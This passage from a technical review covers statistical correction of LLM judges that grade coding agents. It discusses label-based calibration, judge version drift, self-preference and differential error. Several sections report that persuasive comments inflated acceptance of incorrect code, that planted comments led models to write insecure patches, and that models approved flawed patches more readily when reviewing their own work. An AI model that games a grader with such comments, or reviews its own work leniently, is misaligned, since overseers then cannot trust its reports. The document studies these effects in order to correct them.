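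In a simulated example from Arawjo, a judge scored two versions of a feedback tool on 60 practice sessions, using a 25-point scale. The new version was truly 1.5 points better, but its answers were shorter, and the judge favored longer ones. The judge's scores put the new version 0.08 points behind, even though their agreement with the human scores was 0.83, which most people would find reassuring. With only 15 labels for each version, the corrected difference was +1.43 points, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32. Applying the same offset to both versions would have left the difference at −0.08.

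Real savings may be smaller, particularly when comparing two agents. Li simulated audits in which people label both agents' work on the same tasks. For web agents, with 80 labelled tasks, PPI++ intervals were 13% narrower than intervals from the labels alone. For coding agents, they were only 5% narrower. With 20 labelled tasks, the web-agent intervals contained the true difference 89.8% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

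Comparisons benefit less because two agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only a few tasks carry any information about which is better. Li derives a formula for a judge that treats both agents alike, assuming that their outcomes vary equally and so do the judge's errors on them:

gain for a comparison = gain for a single rate × (1 − correlation of the agents' outcomes) / (1 − correlation of the judge's errors)

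The gain is the number of extra labels the judge is equivalent to, as a share of the real labels. For judge 1, it is 60% if there are many unlabelled patches. The gain for a comparison between agents falls to 37.5% if the agents' outcomes correlate at 0.5 and the judge's errors on them correlate at 0.2.

With Rogan-Gladen, a team can also choose which patches to label, for example from an archive with known outcomes. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about 10 good and 10 bad patches, then dividing the remaining labels between good and bad patches according to the judge's errors. For judge 1, their rule gives about four bad patches per good one if the judge passes 30% of the new patches, and about five good patches per bad one if it passes 90%.

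Adding judges to a panel does not solve a shortage of labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that each additional judge uses up labels, because the team has to learn how to weight it and then check that it helps.

### Corrections for subgroups

One pair of error rates is not enough to correct the scores if the judge's error rates differ between kinds of code. In Moon and colleagues' experiment, for example, adding a comment vouching for the code raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rates from 65.2% to 81.8% for correct C++ programs and from 20.7% to 36.5% for incorrect ones.

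Suppose an agent always writes such comments and half of its programs are correct. The judge passes about 59% of all its programs. Correcting that figure with the rates for uncommented code gives (59.2 − 20.7) / 44.5, or about 86%, which is much further from the true 50% than the raw pass rate is. Correcting it with the rates for commented code gives 50%.

The obvious solution is to estimate error rates separately for each group, which requires labels for each one. Four programming languages, with and without such comments, make eight groups, which need 240 labels at 30 per group.

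*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes multicalibration, a way to correct a judge's confidence for many overlapping groups at once. The judge chooses between two answers and gives its confidence that people would prefer the first. Within each group, such as pairs where one answer is much longer, the method compares the average confidence in each confidence band with the share of people who actually preferred the first answer. It adjusts the confidence wherever the two differ too much.

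The method can also reduce bias in groups that nobody has named, as long as the errors follow a pattern in the numerical representation of the text that it uses. Naming a group gives a stronger guarantee, though a weaker one for rare groups. On five sets of human preferences, the method reduced bias and made the judge's predictions more accurate. For code, a team could name groups such as code with self-praising comments or very long patches.

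### When the judge changes version

All of these corrections stop being valid when the judge changes. The five version changes in Sunkavalli's audit shifted average scores by between 19 points (Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6) and 133 points (Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6). If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms, its students' scores would have fallen by 0.74 standard deviations without any change in their writing. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays reduced the false decline to 0.1 points on average, and in 95% of simulated cases the remaining error was within 13 points.

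Detecting a shift takes less work than correcting one and requires no human labels. The team has both versions score the same essays and tests whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time and gave false alarms in 4% to 6% of cases. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift, took about 100 essays. The score changes on individual essays had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, so the average over 20 essays has a standard error of 10 to 23 points, which is too large to detect a 19-point shift reliably.

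Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that new versions would change severity but not agreement. A team could therefore monitor agreement instead, but this requires human scores, is less sensitive (with 20 essays, it detected the 133-point shift 77% of the time), and does not show whether the new version is harsher or more lenient.

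Pass-or-fail verdicts on code carry less information than scores out of 1,000, so 20 patches may be too few to detect a change in the grader. Suppose the old version of the grader accepted every patch in the monitoring set, and the new version rejects a fifth of them. With 20 patches, about four verdicts change. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight. Six changes would all go the same way only about one time in 32, which would be convincing evidence, but it takes about 30 patches to get six changes.

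Saving the old version's scores is important because that version may become unavailable, as Sonnet 4 did during Sunkavalli's study. A fixed set of patches can reveal a change in the judge, but Li points out that it can't reveal new mistakes the judge makes on a new agent's code.

### Labels and facet models

A facet model can also use labels. In the essay audit, Sunkavalli entered the human score as one more rater and fixed its severity at 0, so each judge's severity was measured relative to the human rater instead of the panel's average. A team can do the same with an expert's scores for some of its patches. Test results are harder to use this way because they measure only whether the code works, while the judges may also be scoring readability or scope.

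| Method | What it needs | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facet model | Several judges that share patches, and labels to set the zero point | Each judge has one severity in logits, and all judges respond equally to quality |
| Mean offset | Labelled patches for each judge | The judge is off by the same number of points everywhere |
| Rogan-Gladen | Labelled good and bad patches, which may be from an older batch | The judge's two error rates have not changed |
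| PPI++ | A random sample of the patches in question, with labels | Nothing about the judge's errors |

For individual scores, the facet model is more accurate than a mean offset near the ends of the scale. In the earlier example with scores from 0 to 3, one logit of severity lowered the average score of a patch of quality 1 by about 0.72 points, but that of an excellent patch by only 0.08. Adding a mean offset of 0.72 would raise the excellent patch's average from 2.87 to 3.59, above the maximum of 3. For an average pass rate, PPI++ is safer because its estimate remains valid even when the judge's errors follow no simple pattern.

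The facet model's main advantage is that it can correct a judge that has scored no labelled patches. Suppose judge A is one logit stricter than the expert on the labelled patches. Judge B has scored none of these, but it is half a logit more lenient than A on other patches that both have scored. The model then estimates that B is half a logit stricter than the expert. This works only if B is as severe on the shared patches as on everything else it grades. If the shared patches all come from one agent, and B is more lenient on that agent's code, the model will underestimate B's severity and undercorrect its scores for every other agent.

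## Judges that favour their own or a related model's code

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output higher than equally good output from other models. Family preference is the same tendency toward output from a related model, as when one version of Claude judges another's code. Both could matter a lot for code, since many organisations in a survey reported by Kerner have coding agents review their own work.

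### A severity for each author

The basic facet model gives each judge a single severity. To let severity depend on who wrote the code, we can add a judge-by-author interaction:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − severity − interaction(judge, author) − threshold_k

The interaction is the part of a judge's severity that applies only to one author's code. A value of −1 means the judge is one logit more lenient with that author than its overall severity predicts. The values must sum to 0 across authors for each judge, and across judges for each author. Otherwise, some of a judge's severity or an author's quality could be counted as interaction without changing any prediction.

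Suppose models X and Y both write patches, and each judges all of them from 0 to 3. Every patch has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, both judges have a severity of 1, and the thresholds are −1, 0 and 1. Each judge has an interaction of −1 with its own code and +1 with the other model's code. The average scores are:

| | X's patches | Y's patches | Judge's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
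| Judge X | 2.22 | 0.78 | 1.50 |
| Judge Y | 0.78 | 2.22 | 1.50 |
| Author's average | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

An additive model, which has no interaction term, misses the favouritism completely. It estimates severity and quality from total scores, which are the same for both judges and both authors, so it predicts an average of 1.50 in all four cells. Each true average is 0.72 points above or below that.

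Fit statistics may not reveal the problem either. If the analyst treats all of an author's patches as equally good, the program can fit the extra spread in the scores by moving the outer thresholds from −1 and 1 to about −0.27 and 0.27. Both judges then have an infit of exactly 1. To find the favouritism, the analyst has to average the residuals for each judge-author pair or add a judge-by-author interaction to the model.

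Adding an interaction between judge and author takes a lot of data, because five judges and five authors give 16 independent interactions to estimate. A simpler version gives each judge one term for its own code and ignores the other differences.

### Better code or a biased judge?

A judge may also prefer its own code because that code is better. The scores in the table fit at least three explanations:

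| Explanation | Quality of X's patches | Quality of Y's patches | Judge X's severity on X's and Y's patches | Judge Y's severity on X's and Y's patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agents are equal and both judges are biased | 1 | 1 | 0 and 2 | 2 and 0 |
| Agent Y is better and only judge X is biased | 0 | 2 | −1 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Agent X is better and only judge Y is biased | 2 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 3 and −1 |

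In every row, the two judges' favouritism adds up to four logits, so the scores show that at least one judge is biased, but not how much of the bias belongs to each. Requiring the interactions to sum to 0 selects the first row, but that requirement is a convention.

Test outcomes can show whether a judge favours its own code or is responding to a difference in quality. The analyst sorts the patches by whether they pass the tests, then compares the judge's acceptance rates for the two models within each group. Suppose judge X accepts 72% of its own patches and 54% of model Y's, and that 70% of X's patches and 40% of Y's pass the tests. A judge with no self-preference would produce the same acceptance rates if it accepted 90% of passing patches and 30% of failing ones from either model. But if X accepted 45% of its own failing patches and 30% of Y's, the difference in pass rates could not explain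 that gap.

Without tests, researchers need some other reference for quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted score from the score that a judge gives its own answer. This accounts for quality but not for general leniency, so a judge that gives every answer an extra point would seem to favour itself by a point.

### Regression with human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, account for both. They had nine language models answer 596 prompts and score one another's answers on six criteria, such as completeness and faithfulness. Three trained people also scored each answer. In words, the regression is:

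judge's score = constant + judge's leniency + slope × human score + self coefficient + family coefficient + shift for the criterion + error

The self coefficient applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family coefficient only when a different model from the same family did. If the slope is 0.8 and the self coefficient is 0.25, a judge with no other shifts scores an answer worth 0.5 at 0.40 if another model wrote it and at 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

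GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self coefficients. The coefficients for two older Claude models were close to zero, and Llama 3 8B was significantly harsher on its own output, mainly on faithfulness. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. These effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but the gaps between good models can be just as small.

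Noise in the human scores may account for part of the pattern. The raters agreed little (Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.28), and noise in the reference scores makes the estimated slope too flat. Some of the real difference in quality between models then ends up in the self coefficients, so strong models appear to favour themselves and weak ones appear too self-critical. This is roughly what Spiliopoulou and colleagues found, except that the older GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured itself. They got similar results when they replaced the human scores with the average scores of judges from other families, so noise is less likely to explain the whole effect.

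### Comparing judges on the same author

Another approach needs no reference scores. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open model families chose between answers to 194 chat prompts. Every judge compared every pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge saw its own answers, so the experiment measures only family preference.

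For each judge and author, they calculated support, the share of comparisons that the author's answers won, with ties counting as half. They then split it into parts:

support = overall average + judge's part + author's part + judge-by-author interaction

The obvious test for bias compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. But this comparison includes the author's part, so a judge from a strong family looks biased even if it is fair. The better test compares the support that one family gets from its own judge and from the other three judges:

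| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Difference between judges | Its own judge's support for other families | Difference between authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 points | 46.0% | +16.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 points | 48.6% | +5.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 points | 48.6% | +5.7 points |
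| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 points | 50.1% | −0.4 points |

(The difference for Llama reflects rounding.) The last column mostly measures how good each family's answers are, and its correlation with the families' overall strength is 0.95. This is why it makes Qwen look very biased and Yi look fair. On the better test, Qwen and Yi are equally biased.

Human verdicts did not explain the judges' preference for text from their own family. On the comparisons where two human annotators agreed, adding their verdict to a logistic regression changed the same-family coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382. Familiarity, measured by how predictable the text was to the judge, explained more. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable per token as other text, and adding predictability to the regression cut the coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116. This does not prove that familiarity causes the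 preference, because good text may also be easier for judges to predict.

The judges also changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. Awuni and colleagues count such pairs as ties, which removes the effect of order but also hides any family preference in those pairs. The average lift of 6.7 points may therefore be too low.

The test can be this simple because a judge that must choose between two answers cannot be lenient to both. If judges instead accept or reject patches one at a time, comparing two judges on the same author's patches also picks up differences in their severity, so an analyst has to subtract both the judge's average and the author's average.

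### A Bayesian version

*Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, includes the interaction in a Bayesian model. Each score depends on the grader, the model that wrote the answer and a separate effect for each combination of the two. As in the graded response model, thresholds divide an underlying scale into scores. The Bayesian model gives a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single estimate, which is useful when there is little data. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe an earlier version.

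The model can also simulate scores with a bias removed. In one invented data set, human and model graders seemed to disagree badly, with an alpha below 0. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's estimated severity, the simulated agreement was much higher, so most of the disagreement had come from differences in severity rather than noise.

The examples all use invented data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how common self-preference is. The self-preference example has three graders and two authors, which gives six average scores, but the model has to estimate more than six parameters from them. The prior assumptions therefore determine how much of a high score is attributed to the author's quality and how much to the interaction between grader and author. Constraining the interactions to sum to 0 would fix this, but adding more scores of the same kind would not.

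### Judges without a preference for themselves

Some judges show no favouritism, and some seem to prefer other models' work. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, looked for family preference in scores for health advice in three Indian languages. They compared answers to the same question and subtracted both the human scores and the scores from other judges. Judges rated their own family's answers about the same as other judges did, and chance could easily explain the largest difference, 0.035 standard deviations. But individual judges' scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.09 on average, so the result may not carry over to judges that track quality better.

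Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models and found that eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. Two other models first scored all the answers, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when two other models had written the pair. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest result (+0.307) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest (−0.229).

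The subtraction does not fully separate bias from quality. LongCat would also seem to favour itself if its answers were better than the two scoring models recognised, or had a style that every judge likes. Checking how often the other judges chose LongCat's answers in the same pairs would help. Only 3% of the tasks involved writing code.

### Self-preference in code judging

Code makes it easier to separate bias from quality because researchers can run it. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models, all now old, write Java methods for 184 problems and judge every method as correct or wrong. They had first removed 46 problems with unreliable tests, including some that an empty method could pass. For each judge and author, they calculated a bias coefficient:

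bias coefficient = share of methods the judge accepts − share of methods that pass the tests

GPT-4 had a coefficient of 0.41 for its own methods and 0.19 to 0.35 for those of the other models. It was the only judge that rated its own code significantly more favourably, and the effect size was negligible. Crupi and colleagues conclude that the other judges show no self-preference.

Their table also allows a check that removes both averages. The figures below cover the five judges they considered most reliable and the code those same five models wrote. The last column, calculated before rounding, is the coefficient for the judge's own code, minus the judge's average, minus the author's average, plus the overall average of 0.28.

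| Judge | Coefficient for its own code | Judge's average for all five authors | All five judges' average for this author | Interaction with its own code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.32 | +0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.33 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.26 | −0.05 |

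Positive values mean leniency here, unlike in the facet formula. GPT-4's extra leniency toward its own code shrinks to 7 percentage points, partly because the other judges also overrated that code. With about 150 methods per model, the standard error is roughly 4 points, so even this effect is borderline. The average effect across all five judges is close to zero.

The bias coefficient also has a weakness, because it depends on how much of the code is good. The fair judge in the earlier example accepts 72% of its own patches, of which 70% are good, and 54% of Y's, of which 40% are good. Its coefficients are 0.02 for its own patches and 0.14 for Y's, so it appears biased against itself. The same effect could partly hide real self-preference in a strong model.

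All the judges had negative coefficients for methods that people wrote, with an average of −0.45 among the five reliable ones. This is expected because the researchers kept only human methods that pass the tests, and a judge cannot accept more than 100% of them. Comparing only correct methods is more informative. GPT-4 accepted 53% of the correct human methods and 72% of all correct methods, so it must have accepted at least 72% of the correct ones that models wrote. Human code may be less natural to GPT-4, as Crupi and colleagues suggest. But the human methods cover all 184 problems, while the correct model-written ones cover only problems that some model could solve, so the human code may instead have been harder to judge.

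Other evidence on code points to stronger self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures it as a ratio, where 1 means no preference. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that judges recognised as their own. Familiarity does not fully explain the preference, because the ratio was still 1.48 among the outputs that judges found most predictable. The corresponding ratio for health questions was 1.03.

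Cuadron and Gupta's GPT judges were less strict with their own work. Half of every agent's implementations were wrong by design, so a higher share of correct code cannot explain this. The judges may have favoured their own code, or they may have had trouble seeing their own mistakes, since a model that misunderstands a request when writing the code may misunderstand it again when judging. The interaction between judge and author would be the same in either case, but telling the judge to be impartial would help only if the cause is favouritism.

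The simplest precaution is to ignore a judge's verdicts on code from its own model family. With three unrelated judges that also write code, each agent is still scored by two judges, and the patches those pairs share keep all three judges linked. With only two such judges, each agent would be scored by a single judge that scores no other agent, so the judges would have no shared patches to link them.

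### When the patch is the judge's own earlier turn

A coding agent often reviews a patch in the same conversation in which it wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes the review more lenient. Ten models wrote patches for issues from SWE-bench and rated their correctness out of 10. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user message in a new conversation. In the other two versions, the model rated the patch either in the same reply in which it wrote it or in a later turn of the same conversation.

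Models often rated the same patch higher when it appeared in the conversation as their own work. Merely telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference. In a related test, changing the stated author usually shifted security-risk ratings by no more than half a point. The researchers also planted comments in the code that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work.

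The ratings also became less accurate. Khullar and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC was 0.99 when GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when it had written them in an earlier turn and 0.89 when it wrote and rated them in the same reply. Adding the same bonus to every patch would not have changed the AUROC. It fell because ratings rose more for wrong patches than for correct ones, so subtracting a single judge-by-author interaction would not restore the lost accuracy.

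These bad patches seem to have been easy to spot, since the AUROC was 0.99 and the judges in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment did far worse on agents' finished work. The drop could be larger or smaller on harder cases. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

Developers usually check a judge on stored patches that people or other models wrote, but this test can miss the problem entirely. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if it had written them, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. This comparison changes the judge as well as the author, but across pairs of models, the inflation was also strongest when a model rated patches it had really written.

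Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good patches and 10% of bad ones in a fixed test, but 40% of bad ones when it reviews its own work in the same conversation. If half of its patches are good, it passes 65% of them. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the rates from the fixed test, then estimates the share of good patches as (65 − 10) / 80, or about 69%, instead of 50%. To get the right rates, the team has to have the agent write new patches and judge them in the conversation format it will use in practice, then run the tests on those patches. Reviewing each patch in a new conversation is easier and avoids the bias from the earlier turn, but the judge may still prefer code that looks like its own.

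## Judge error that changes with the coding agent

A judge's error rates can depend on which agent wrote the code, even when the judge is unrelated to that agent. Statisticians call this differential error. It matters most when a team uses a judge to decide whether to replace its agent with a new version. Using the same judge for both versions doesn't make the comparison fair if its error rates differ between them. For example, if the judge accepts 30% of the old version's bad patches and 42% of the new version's, the new version will score higher even if both solve the same number of tasks.

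### Thirty-five agents, three judges

Li measured how judge error varies by coding agent, using 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. All of them use mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that lets a model work through shell commands, so they differ mainly in the model. Li took each submission's patches for the same 250 issues and had three judges decide whether each patch resolved its issue. The judges received the issue and the patch but could not run code. An outage removed a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, from the main analysis. The result of the recorded test run was the reference outcome.

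| Judge | Median false acceptance rate | Range across the 35 agents | Median false rejection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

The wide ranges could arise even if the judges treated all agents alike, because agents fail on different issues and bad patches are harder to spot on some issues than on others. Li therefore compared only patches for the same issue with the same test outcome, and shuffled the agents' names among them 9,999 times. If a judge's errors depended only on the issue and the outcome, the real data would look like a typical shuffle. For all three judges, acceptance rates varied more between agents in the real data than in any shuffle.

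The Rogan-Gladen correction can reuse old labels if the judge's errors depend only on whether the work is correct. That assumption is false for these judges and agents, although Lee and colleagues call it mild and realistic.

Judges accepted a larger share of the bad patches from stronger agents. On the same issues, the false acceptance rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the better half of the agents than for the other half, and its correlation with the agents' success rates was between 0.76 and 0.87. Judges also accepted a larger share of the stronger agents' good patches, but that increase was smaller, so the Youden index was lower for stronger agents.

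Li later repeated the analysis with eight submissions built on OpenHands, a different agent program. The average correlation between success rate and false acceptance was 0.94, and only 4 of the 40,320 possible orderings of the eight agents would give a correlation as strong. The pattern is therefore not limited to mini-SWE-agent, but the follow-up used the same 250 issues and the same judges.

### Why the failures of strong agents get through

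Cases where the tests are wrong and the judges are right probably don't explain the trend. Li had GPT-5.5 check a sample of patches against the maintainers' own fix and test changes, without seeing the test outcome. It disagreed with the test result for 41 of 175 failed patches that most judges had accepted, but about equally often for strong and weak agents (a correlation of −0.003). However, GPT-5.5 may make some of the same errors as the judges, and no human reviewers have checked the sample yet.

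Strong agents may also write more persuasive closing messages about their work. The judges in the main experiment never saw these messages, but many teams show them to judges, so Li ran a randomized test on 2,100 combinations of agent and issue. Each judge graded the patch alone, with the agent's own message, and with the same agent's message from another issue. Adding the agent's own message changed false acceptance by −1.5 points for Gemini, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. All three changes could be due to chance, and the intervals rule out average increases of more than about 1 to 3.5 points.

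A simpler explanation is that strong agents' failing patches are closer to correct. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) used detailed test records to sort the failing patches of 15 systems. The share of failing patches that passed at least some of the tests the fix was meant to make pass was 3.8% for the weakest system and 29.8% for the strongest. A judge that reads the code may reasonably find such patches more convincing, though they still fail.

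A judge's error can also depend on an agent's habits. Li also studied two customer-service agents whose instructions prohibited calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The official score depended only on the final state of the database, and by that score Claude's success rate on retail tasks was 9 points higher. GPT-6 Sol applied a stricter standard, and its verdicts put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points. It cited the rule in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude conversations that were successful by the official score. A judge of code whose prompt mentions a style guide could produce a similar reversal.

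### Twenty upgrades

Before seeing any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of submissions, mostly from successive model releases such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. With three judges, this gave 60 comparisons. The test runs showed an improvement in nine pairs and were inconclusive for the other eleven.

The judges reached a different conclusion from the tests in 11 of the 60 comparisons. They missed an improvement in three, and in the other eight, the upgrades mentioned earlier, they found an improvement that the test results did not establish. In one of the eight, a new setup for Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of solved issues by −0.4 points according to the tests (95% interval −5.2 to +4.4), but by +9.6 points according to GPT-6 Sol's verdicts (3.2 to 16.0). The test estimate was also positive for six of the eight upgrades, so the judges were more often overconfident than wrong about the direction.

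Eleven disagreements is fewer than one would expect from ordinary judging mistakes alone. In Li's simulations, judges with the same accuracy but no differential error disagreed with the tests in about a third of comparisons, mostly by missing real improvements. Differential error partly offsets ordinary mistakes, because ordinary mistakes shrink the apparent gap between two agents and extra leniency toward the stronger agent widens it. Averaged over the 60 comparisons, differential error added 6.8 points to the newer version's apparent gain and ordinary mistakes removed 4.0, leaving a net bias of 2.8 points toward the newer version.

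### Why an old calibration can make things worse

Labelling patches is expensive, so a team may want to measure the judge's error rates on the old agent and reuse them for the new one. Reusing them removes the error that shrinks the measured gap between the two agents but magnifies the error that widens it.

Suppose half of the old agent's patches are good, and the judge passes 90% of its good patches and 30% of its bad ones, which gives a Youden index of 0.6. The new agent is slightly better, with 52% good patches. The judge also passes 90% of its good patches, but it passes 42.5% of its bad ones.

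| | Old agent | New agent | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True share of good patches | 50.0% | 52.0% | 2.0 points |
| Judge's pass rate | 60.0% | 67.2% | 7.2 points |
| Pass rate corrected with the old error rates | 50.0% | 62.0% | 12.0 points |

The differential part of the error is the change in the judge's two acceptance rates, weighted by the new agent's mix of patches:

differential part = change for good patches × share of good patches + change for bad patches × share of bad patches

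In the example, this is 0 × 0.52 + 0.125 × 0.48 = 0.06. The gain in the judge's pass rate is then:

judged gain = old Youden index × true gain + differential part = 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.072

Subtracting the true gain gives the error of the raw comparison:

raw error = differential part − (1 − old Youden index) × true gain = 0.06 − 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.052

The Rogan-Gladen correction divides the judged gain by the old index. That restores the true gain to its full size, but it also divides the differential part:

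error after correction = differential part / old Youden index = 0.06 / 0.6 = 0.10

The correction has nearly doubled the error. If the true gain and the differential part are both positive and the index is 0.6, the correction reduces the error only when the differential part is less than 15% of the true gain. That limit is 3 points for a gain of 20 points and 0.3 points for a gain of 2 points.

In Li's data, correcting with the old version's error rates raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The judges' typical Youden indices on these pairs were only 0.19 to 0.38. Dividing the average differential part of 6.8 points by an index of 0.3 gives about 23 points, so the formula accounts for the size of the damage fairly well. Some of the increase is noise, because the correction also magnifies random error in the estimated rates. It multiplied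 the average error by about 1.7 for simulated judges without differential error and by 5.2 for the real judges. The damage also depends on the judge. For Claude Opus 5.5, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the patches it graded before the outage.

A shared calibration can even produce a confident answer in the wrong direction. In Fiedler's biology comparison, one model was truly 4.8 points better than the other, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4. The judge's Youden index was only 0.09 for that model and 0.38 for the other, which should have been a warning.

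Fiedler recommends reporting each model's index and the difference between the indices. A shared calibration can still mislead when that difference is small. On mathematics questions, the same judge's indices for the two models were not detectably different and the models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put the first model 8.9 points behind the second.

### Calibrating by type of work, or labelling again

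If the judge's errors depend on features of the work, such as its length, a team could estimate error rates for each type of work and apply them to any agent. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show that this is valid when the features explain all of the difference between agents and the labels cover every type of work. The second condition is hard to meet. Their simulation divided agents' work into 48 types by length, task family and number of tool calls. With 600 labels, only 21% of an agent's work belonged to types with at least five successes and five failures. With 4,800, the share was still only 80%.

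Checking a random 12% sample of the agent's current output gave a typical error of about 2 points, compared with 8 to 19 points for the calibration by type. In a separate simulation of four agents, using a single pair of error rates never produced the correct ranking in 250 attempts, even though both rates were exact averages.

To compare two versions, Li recommends a paired audit, which applies PPI++ to a random sample of tasks labelled for both versions. This removes differential error whatever its source, but the judge adds little precision. For coding agents, it narrows the average 95% interval by the 5% reported earlier, from 14.9 points to 14.2.

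Close comparisons therefore need many labels. Suppose two versions have different outcomes on a quarter of tasks, and one is 5 points better. By Li's formula, we would need about 780 labelled tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference on future tasks without a judge. Adding a judge with the typical correlation for coding judges in the study reduces that to about 740, which is still more than the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

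*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) finds a similar limit for chat models. It uses past human comparisons to interpret judges' verdicts on a new model, and proves that more judge comparisons cannot remove the uncertainty in the human scale.

### Style and surrounding software

The company Faros AI also found scores that depended on which coding agent wrote the patch, using a different kind of judge. Its judge uses the checklist method of Raghavendra and colleagues and scores each patch from 0 to 1. Faros sells evaluations built on this judge, so it has an interest in showing that the problem exists and can be corrected.

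Faros AI's *The effort halo* reports an audit of patches that passed none of their task's tests. If tests are the standard, all of these patches failed completely, so their average score should not depend on which model wrote them. On tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, a model that solved 16% of the tasks averaged 0.86 on such patches, higher than a model that solved 33%. Four newer systems that each solved between 58% and 68% of their tasks had averages up to 0.10 apart. The system with the highest average solved 60% of its tasks, and the one with the lowest solved 66%.

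The audit also compared systems that use the same model inside different software. Its scores for failed patches appear below, next to the share of tasks each system solved. Those shares come from Gerek and colleagues and seem to describe the same submissions.

| Model | Surrounding software | Average score on failed patches | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agentless | 0.68 | 51.1% |
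| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tools | 0.62 | 50.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent | 0.47 | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | Agentless | 0.61 | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | SWE-agent | 0.40 | 26.0% |

The software changes how well the whole system works, even though Faros AI calls this its strongest test of style because the model's ability is held constant. For both models, the software with the higher score also solved more tasks, so much of the 0.21 difference between Agentless and SWE-agent could come from failures that were closer to correct. The four systems with similar solve rates are better evidence of a style effect.

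Comments in failed patches barely affected the average score. Adding neutral comments changed it by −0.009, adding comments that praised the patch changed it by +0.003, and removing the original comments changed it by −0.006. By contrast, comments could easily sway the older judges in Moon and colleagues' experiment. Models whose failures scored too high also tended to write more logging code, but when Faros added logging, error handling and comments to 149 failed Python patches, the average score fell by 0.05. Faros concludes by elimination that the judge responds to the overall structure of the code, but has not tested this directly.

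Whatever the cause, the audit treats this error as a style offset, the amount by which the judge scores one agent's code too high or too low. Faros now counts two agents as tied if their scores differ by less than 0.07, or about ten points of solve rate. For close comparisons, it estimates each agent's offset from a small set of tasks with working tests and subtracts it from the agent's score. Faros reports that this recovered most of the lost ranking accuracy on held-out data but gives no figures.

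### How the same scores can rank systems well

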